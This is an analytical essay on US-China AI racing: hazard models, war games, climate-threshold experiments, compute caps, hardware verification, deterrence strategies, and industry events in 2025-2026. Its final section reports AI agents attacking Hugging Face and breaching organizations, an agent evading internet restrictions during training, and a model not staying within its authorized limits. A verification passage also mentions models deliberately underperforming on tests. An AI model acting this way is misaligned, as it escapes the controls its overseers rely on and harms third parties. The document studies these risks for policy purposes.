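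The likelihood of this is still disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These were opinions about systems that did not yet exist, so they cannot be used to set a value for h.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would increase the danger because it would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose a system is unsafe and each developer able to build it has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody deploys it is 5 percent with one developer, 23 percent with five and 40 percent with ten.

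Fast copying is a serious problem for the optimistic argument because it increases the number of developers who can make the same fatal mistake. A 2020 survey already counted 72 projects in 37 countries working toward AGI, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete at the frontier, but cheaper methods would later let more of them reach a given level of capability.

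The danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other, since no government gains if another country loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments could similarly share AI safety methods, even while they compete.

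### Damage without a single disaster

Some AI risks do not fit the hazard formula because nothing dramatic has to happen in any one year. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less need to satisfy people. Anyone who refuses to automate will lose ground to competitors who automate, so people could gradually give up control even if every AI system does what its user wants.

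Gradual progress makes this problem worse, because people may not find any single step alarming enough to resist. A stable balance between two countries would not help, since both would be under pressure to automate as long as they competed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will fail to use the political power they still have. Governments could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for people, but they would have to act while voters still had influence.

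Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes a different slow process in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Cyberattacks, manipulation and economic upheaval could each be survivable but leave institutions less able to cope with the next problem.

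How risk adds up depends heavily on the speed of recovery. Suppose a society has 100 units of spare capacity, loses 5 in each disruption and rebuilds 4 a year. It will run out after 100 years with one disruption a year, or after about 17 years with two. If it rebuilds as fast as it loses capacity, it will never run out. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so Kasirzadeh's account describes how risk could accumulate but does not establish how likely that is. It does imply that a long period without a catastrophe is poor evidence of safety if institutions are weakening during it.

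### Learning from small failures

Optimists can reply that gradual progress gives people a chance to learn. If capabilities grow in small steps, the first failures should be small too, and developers can correct their methods before more powerful systems arrive, which a sudden jump would not allow. If these lessons accumulate, the annual hazard could fall as the rivalry continues.

Nuclear history gives this reply some support. The Cuban crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link the following year, and they have not had as dangerous a crisis since. Barrett and colleagues also find that simple measures could greatly reduce the risk. In their model, if one country kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, its rival would have more time to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 percent a year to 0.5 percent. If both did so, it would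 fall to 0.3 percent.

But people do not always act on warnings. Hellman's example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Its tires failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. Airlines kept flying the plane despite years of these failures, until a burst tire led to a fuel leak, a fire and a crash. Rendall and colleagues see similar complacency about nuclear weapons, where governments treat the absence of war as proof that deterrence will always work.

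AI developers also have to learn about systems that keep changing, so a safeguard that contains one model may fail with its successor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that detecting a danger helps little unless developers can stop or slow down in response, and racing makes that harder.

Suppose that, with unchanged precautions, advances in capability would double the hazard every two years. Developers would then need better precautions that cut the hazard by 29 percent a year just to keep it constant, and by 36 percent a year to make it fall by a tenth annually. Small steps in capability make it possible to learn how to improve precautions, but the hazard falls only if those improvements reduce it faster than advances in capability raise it.

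## War games and laboratory experiments

Precautions can keep a long rivalry safe only if people continue to take them under pressure. War games and laboratory experiments put people under a mild version of that pressure. In a war game, players act as governments or companies and decide how to respond to a crisis. In an experiment, participants usually play a much simpler game for money, and researchers change one rule at a time. War games look more like an AI race, but experiments are better at showing cause and effect.

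### A claimed breakthrough

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which participants advised an American president during a crisis over AGI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed that it had crossed a performance threshold that represented AGI, and asked for government support. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of AGI simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

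All the participants faced the same events but disagreed about what AGI would be worth to the first country to have it. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

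Participants also split over safety. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up their own country's. Those who emphasized safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

This supports the optimists' view that belief in a finish line makes governments more willing to take risks. But the participants chose their own beliefs, and those who already favored confrontation may have been readier to believe in a decisive advantage. RAND also presented AGI as a threshold in every run, so the exercise can't show whether the same people would have been calmer about a series of small advances. All the participants advised the American president, so China's program was scripted and could not react to what they did.

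Predd and colleagues also found that participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true, when the company asking for help had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage.

### Intelligence Rising

Players of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising usually form four teams, which represent large technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. AI improves in steps over several rounds, but the teams also have a final goal, which is to reach a very powerful form of AI before their competitors. The game's developers based their main analysis on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years.

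The war game developers cited in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) found that technology companies generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". International agreements emerged repeatedly, but it was often unclear whether they would hold.

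Problems such as misinformation and bias appeared well before the most powerful systems did, so the players had some warning, and they raced anyway. This is some evidence against the view that visible steps produce caution, but it is an imperfect test because the players knew that something much more powerful was coming.

The results of a war game can depend heavily on who runs it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The export ban is evidence of what those players were willing to do, but the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgment and doesn't show what China would do.

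### Breakwater and the missing comparison

RAND designed another game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's questions: when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how beliefs about the path and timing of AI progress affect their risk tolerance, and what makes the competition more or less stable. An attacker might want to secure a lead or to keep its rival from reaching AGI first, so the game applies to races with and without a finish line. RAND presents its conclusions as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

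A direct test would give some games a known AGI threshold and others steady progress with no threshold, and keep everything else the same. It would need far more than six games. If all three games with a threshold ended in an attack and none of the three without one did, a split that extreme would still occur by chance one time in ten. Even if a threshold raised the true rate of attacks from 20 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 23 games of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

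Girven, describing the "Day After" exercises for RAND's newsletter on AGI, calls them a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about the subject. That is fair if it means which options people think of and where they get confused, but more sessions don't correct a bias in the rules. If the designers have assumed that AGI is decisive, or that an export ban makes war more likely, every session will repeat the assumption. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI would affect relations between states, and that game also assumes that AGI arrives.

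The players also have little to lose, whereas a real president who orders an attack may start a war. Some players may try a bold move just to see what happens, while others may be unusually careful because colleagues are watching. The games are also short. RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, a related series on foreign exploitation of unrest over AI, lasted two hours each, which leaves little room for the slow loss of trust or gradual learning that a rivalry lasting decades would involve.

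### A danger point that people can see

Controlled experiments have tested more generally whether people will pay to avoid a shared disaster if they don't know exactly where it begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports the best-known of these experiments, run with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The researchers had climate change in mind but did not tell the students, who played a game about buying poker chips.

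The students played in groups of ten. The researchers gave each student €11, which they could use to buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought too few, every member lost a much larger sum, which came partly out of a separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

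Barrett and Dannenberg varied whether the students knew the exact threshold and loss. When either was uncertain, every value in its range was equally likely, and a spinning wheel determined the value after everybody had bought their chips.

| Uncertain element | Chips needed | Loss per student | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
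| None | 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that knew the threshold almost always succeeded, and both failures happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets but bought only about half as many chips. In 16 of those 20 groups disaster was certain before the wheel turned, and in the other four it was at least 80 percent likely.

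The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and nine students buy 15 chips each. If the tenth also buys 15, the group is safe and that student finishes with €32.50. If the tenth buys none, everyone suffers the loss and that student finishes with €22.75. Students earn more by keeping their promises because each contribution is essential.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is essential. Once the group has 100, another chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. Each student therefore does best if somebody else buys it, even though it is worth €2 to the group, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was unknown, 82 percent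 bought fewer, or 75 percent if the loss was uncertain too.

Reducing the uncertainty helps only if it becomes small enough. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that cooperation succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in between. With the payoffs in the 2012 experiment, a player would recoup the price of an expensive chip only if the range spanned fewer than about 16 chips. The actual range was 100, so halving it would have left the dilemma in place. In other threshold experiments, groups did especially badly when they did not know how likely each threshold was, though early offers to contribute and share the cost fairly helped.

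*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested a situation closer to a race with no threshold. It compared an uncertain threshold with purely gradual harm, in which each missing contribution makes things slightly worse. People contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold, but still too little to be safe.

### Finish lines and danger lines

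These results count against the view that a race without a clear line is easier to manage. If the chips represent precautions, people took enough precautions only when they could see where disaster began. Gradual AI progress might never show governments a clear threshold, and a long series of small risks could leave each government hoping that others will take the precautions.

But crossing the line in these experiments hurts everybody, whereas the first to cross the finish line of a race wins a prize. A government might know exactly which capability would bring dominance and have no idea which would cause a loss of control. It would then have the strongest reason to race and the weakest basis for shared restraint. The safest situation would be one with no decisive prize and a well-understood danger, and continuous progress can be expected to provide at most the first of these conditions.

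The number of players also matters, because each of ten students can more easily leave the buying to others than either of two governments can. Suppose two people play the uncertain version, with the range scaled down to between 20 and 40 chips. Each chip within that range now lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points and returns €0.80 to its buyer instead of €0.20. If the loss were also €19 or more instead of €15, the expensive chips would pay for themselves, and two players who trusted each other could reach safety even without knowing the threshold. Two governments facing a catastrophe far worse than the burden of preventing it might therefore do better than the students.

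However, the students were not rivals. One student's chips never helped another to overtake them, whereas a country that slows down to test its AI may lose ground to one that doesn't. Unlike most players in war games, the students had real money at stake, but the risk of losing €15 is a poor proxy for the risk of losing a war.

### Playing without a last round

Other experiments more closely model the difference between a definite and an indefinite race. Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some knew which round would be the last, while others played games in which another round was always possible. Both kinds of game had the same expected length. Students cooperated more when there was no known last round. This result, which the theory of repeated games predicts, supports the optimists.

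In Dal Bó's games, however, neither player grew stronger over time. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had people bargain over money while their bargaining strength changed. A higher chance of future rounds led to more wasteful outcomes. The commitment problem behind preventive war explains this, because a longer future gives the declining player more to lose. Having no fixed last round therefore helped people cooperate when their relative strength was stable, but a long future made agreement harder when strength was shifting. An AI rivalry could resemble either case, depending on how much power each new lead brings and how soon the other side catches up.

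## Analyses of whether limits on AI could be agreed and verified

Unlike players in a laboratory game, governments often cannot see whether a rival has kept its word, and inspections close enough to find out might reveal information the inspecting country could use in a war. Any agreement to limit AI would have to solve this problem. Some strategists doubt that an agreement can do so, and have proposed ways to keep the rivalry stable without a treaty.

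### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to deter cheating may also reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a country gains 2 points if it cheats successfully and loses 8 if inspectors catch it. It gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of detection is at least 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the inspecting country secrets worth 0.1 points, and that the agreement is worth 4 points to that country. The inspecting country will exploit the secrets once the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent. Inspections that catch between 20 and 40 percent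 of violations can therefore support an agreement. If successful cheating is instead worth 12 points, the chance of detection must be at least 60 percent, and no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Loose inspections are therefore enough only when a country would gain little by cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

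Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections Iraq allowed could not convince Washington that the programs had stopped, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, but spies could check on battleships without permission.

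The access inspectors need also depends on what an agreement limits. They would need to visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing nuclear explosives such as plutonium, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require access to many military bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

According to a New Books Network summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a country's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make arms control agreements easier to reach.

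### The dead zone and the AI cartel

In their chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look so alike that a superficial inspection could not tell them apart. AI is also used in so much of a country's economy and armed forces that a thorough inspection would reveal far more than whether the country was complying. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the host country's army, but inspecting an AI model might require access to its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

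AI could also make other weapons harder to identify. A cargo ship that steers itself needs no crew quarters, so a navy could fit one with missiles and leave it looking like any other merchant vessel.

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry cryptographic watermarks, use special chips, run on separate networks or reach decisions in ways that people can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same rules to buy its members' military AI.

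Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a precedent for making similar technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and launched the space rockets from pads above ground. They made each choice for practical reasons, but the difference let outsiders tell a weapon from a civilian rocket.

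Companies might join because governments are valuable customers and could exclude firms that refuse. American chemical manufacturers accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A serious weakness of the proposal is that a missing watermark does not prove a system is civilian, even though a watermark can prove that a system is military. The cartel would need audits to catch members who left watermarks off military systems, and audits would bring back the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. The rules would also do little about a civilian model that could carry out a cyberattack or escape human control.

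Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if any secret lead were short and brought a limited advantage, and if the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore depends on much of the optimistic argument already being true. They also assume that outsiders will see most breakthroughs because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026 count against that assumption.

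### A cap on training compute

Proposals to limit AI usually start with chips, because inspectors can count them and few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

A treaty could cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international authority monitor every training run above a set number of operations.

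Developers keep learning to do more with each operation, which complicates limits on computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Davidson and Eth's figure, a doubling every six months, implies a factor of four.

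The table applies several rates to a cap of 10²⁶ operations, which would have allowed GPT-5 if Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is right. The last column assumes that developers run Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations once needed for what 10²⁶ achieves after three years | Cap needed after three years to keep capability constant | Chips needed to reach that cap in about ten months |
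|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

A fixed cap would therefore lose most of its effect within a few years, much as better ships and multiple warheads weakened earlier arms limits. AI research by AI systems could speed this up. If algorithms began to improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would become ninefold, and after three years the cap would allow what once took about 7 × 10²⁸ operations.

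These rates may exaggerate the danger from small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past gains were much larger for big training runs than for small ones. If that continues, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would benefit less from new methods than the table suggests.

A falling cap on computation could in principle keep up with gains in efficiency. The simplest version would follow a fixed schedule, such as a two-thirds cut each year, so that governments did not have to renegotiate it constantly. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, permitted capability, measured in equivalent operations, would still double annually. If efficiency improved only 1.8-fold a year, permitted capability would fall by 40 percent annually, and governments would face pressure to abandon the cap. Basing the cap on measured progress would avoid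 such errors, but the companies with the best measurements would also have the most to gain by understating that progress.

Even a perfectly set cap on training would leave gaps. Developers could get around it through distillation, and a model can do better on hard problems if it uses more computation on each answer. The draft treaty also provides for a list of approved AI methods, which could close some of these gaps and slow efficiency gains, but inspectors would find a forbidden method much harder to detect than a forbidden data center.

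Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an agreement does not need to freeze AI capabilities. They reason that new methods help large developers as well as small ones, so whoever has the most chips should stay ahead and can use its better systems for defense. They propose governing whichever models are most advanced at the time, with governments continuing to renegotiate the thresholds.

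Their answer is stronger for the balance between two countries than for absolute dangers. If both countries obey the same cap and learn at the same rate, neither gains on the other. But a model that can help design a pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models exist, unless those models can stop the attack. The balance could also tip if one country learned faster. If its efficiency improved sixfold a year and its rival's only threefold, it would get eight times as much from the same cap after three years.

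### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known data centers, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They ask which task would fail first if dangerous AI needed less and less computing power.

Monitoring known data centers should remain feasible, though it would cost more. Inspectors could watch the chips, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations. If they still had doubts, they could shut the site down. Tracking new chips should also work for some time, because so few factories can produce them.

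Efforts to find hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but they may miss smaller sites. With 10,000 H100s, a developer could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, so a secret project could exceed even the original cap from a site near the limit of what satellites can detect. In the table's middle case, after the cap had fallen for three years, inspectors would need to find sites with a few hundred chips.

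Public records already help somewhat with verification. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites, and governments with spies and access to sales records could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

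If an agreement tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to find only those that existed when it began. Those chips would gradually wear out and fall behind rivals' newer ones. With an early agreement, inspectors would have fewer hidden chips to find and more time before small clusters became dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips and consider only technical obstacles, so their conclusions about monitoring and tracking may be too optimistic.

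### What a chip could prove

Better hardware could ease the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes the data going in and out. The second processors in a data center would combine their records and produce a signed statement, for example that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations. The other country could check the signature without seeing the model, its training data or the exact number of operations.

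The same equipment could confirm roughly where a chip is, which training methods a developer used, or whether a model scored below an agreed limit on a test. It could also enforce rules, such as by stopping unlicensed training runs. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would raise the chance of detecting violations while revealing fewer secrets.

Each government would have to trust the device and its protection against the other government's engineers. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. They also suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. Such a sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 had been. A large secret training run would require many altered devices, but stealing a finished model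 might require only one.

Tests of what a model can do are even harder to trust. A developer could train a model to perform badly on purpose, a problem Petrie and colleagues consider unsolved. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Hardware can therefore give much better evidence of how much computation went into a model than of how dangerous it is.

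Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such controls as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". It also warns that they depend on a few companies dominating chip production, and that this dominance will not last forever. A government that waits for a crisis before developing this equipment would have to negotiate an agreement limited to what inspectors and cameras could check.

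### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the most widely discussed plan, mutual assured AI malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the threat of sabotage, which could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing data centers, to discourage any bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

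Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would be credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

Continuous progress makes that problem worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang particularly fear the point at which AI takes over AI research completely. But the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads can increase gradually, and no level along the way, whether 30, 50 or 80 percent, is clearly the moment to act.

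Suppose that attacking a rival would do a government 10 points of harm, and that the rival will take 20 steps that each do the government 1 point of harm. No single step is worth a war, but all 20 together are. A government that considers only the next step will never attack, while one that looks ahead may want to attack early. The rival cannot tell which kind it faces. Small steps therefore make the warning less clear without removing the reason to attack, and Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

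A threshold that everyone recognized would make the threat clearer. Governments could try to agree on one, such as a limit on how much AI research may proceed without human approval, but they would need a way to verify compliance.

### Deterrence and resilience

Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, starts from the attacks that mutual sabotage would threaten and asks how to prevent them. He describes three approaches:

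- **Protect and preempt:** a country defends, hides or duplicates its AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, or strikes its rival's forces first.
- **Threaten and respond:** it promises to retaliate.
- **Reassure and reward:** it makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans.

The ways to prevent attacks on an AI program all have drawbacks. Defenses are expensive, and an attacker can choose the weakest point. Retaliation works poorly against secret sabotage if the victim cannot prove who did it. Threatening only to damage the attacker's AI program may not deter a country that is behind, because it might gladly sacrifice its weaker program to destroy a stronger one. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also makes it more capable.

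The approaches can also undermine one another. A country cannot both make its data centers invulnerable, to deter an attack, and leave them exposed, to reassure its rival. Mueller recommends measures that avoid this conflict, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. He also advises leaders not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring, because a frightened rival may believe such claims.

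Mueller notes that China might not want to attack. If it expects to copy American advances and put them to better use, destroying the laboratories that produce them would be self-defeating. Fast copying can therefore weaken the motive for preventive attack, unless the follower thinks the next advance will be decisive.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, turn some of this advice into a strategy for the United States. Under "Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry able to survive attacks and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons, rather than try to win or slow the race. The developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired the strategy.

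The strategy is meant to work whatever course AI takes, but it would be easier to carry out if progress were gradual, because countermeasures take time to build. It also leaves a security dilemma, since a rival may see weapons designed to defeat its new forces as preparations for an attack.

### Mutual restraint

Mazarr's own proposal relies much more directly on the assumption that progress will be gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. On that view, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest, and the greater danger is a series of terrorist attacks, cyberattacks and accidents.

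Under one proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would gather better intelligence, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public for AI-related disasters. Unlike advice to stay ahead, both countries can follow this advice at once. But neither would slow down, so the risks of developing more powerful AI would remain.

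A promise not to attack is easy to make and break. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove distrust, and that the outlook could change if a single profound threshold appeared. He thinks resilience would then soften the shock. His strategy could therefore still help if his forecast is wrong, but its case for restraint is weakest if AI begins to improve much faster or in secret.

| Approach | Does it need gradual progress? | Does it need visible progress? |
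|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage | No; a clear threshold would make the threat easier to understand | Yes; a government must detect a dangerous project in time to stop it |
| Mueller's mix of defense, threats and reassurance | No, but slower change gives leaders more time to prepare | Partly; identifying an attacker matters more than measuring its AI |
| Rideout | No, though countermeasures take time to build | Partly; it is hard to counter an unknown weapon |
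| Mutual restraint | Yes; it assumes that no single step is decisive | Yes; each country must be confident that it is not falling far behind |

Strategies based on resilience could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Mazarr advises hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no attack could destroy it. The enforcement system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would instead gather chips into known facilities, where inspectors could watch them and cut the power. A country that followed Mazarr's advice would be safer from a first strike but would have many more places to conceal a violation.

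## What governments and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the leading AI developers stayed within months of one another, and their models improved mostly in small steps. Optimists expect rivals in that position to feel less pressure and start bargaining over limits. Governments and companies began discussing limits, but they also kept increasing their investment in AI. Most of the companies' pauses came after their own systems had broken into other people's computers.

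### Acceleration

In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump declared that America was going to win the AI race. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* objected that nobody had made the goal clear, whereas everyone had understood what it meant to build an atomic bomb before Hitler or put a man on the Moon. By September 2026, Trump was saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). On September 26, a day after announcing talks with China on AI risks, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

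Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending. Rivalry explains only part of this increase, because data centers also earn money and a company without close competitors might still build many of them.

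A change in Anthropic's safety policy is more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new policy on February 24, 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

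### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started. After its own models breached three organizations, Anthropic halted outside tests of the models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

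On September 20, another OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported days later that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

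OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. By early December it was unclear whether the pause was still in force, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. The Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in speeding up AI research had helped convince him that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He thought that delaying critically capable models by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

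The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, so he wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips.

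Acting alone, Anthropic could carry out only the promise on evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and that Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed pacing was needed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied three days later that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

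Within hours, OpenAI matched the promise of inspection, but no rival promised to match a specific reduction in speed. This would make sense if companies would rather admit evaluators than give up months of progress. Inspection could still make a later agreement on speed easier to trust.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These terms concern oversight rather than the speed of AI development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

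### Anthropic's six-week delay

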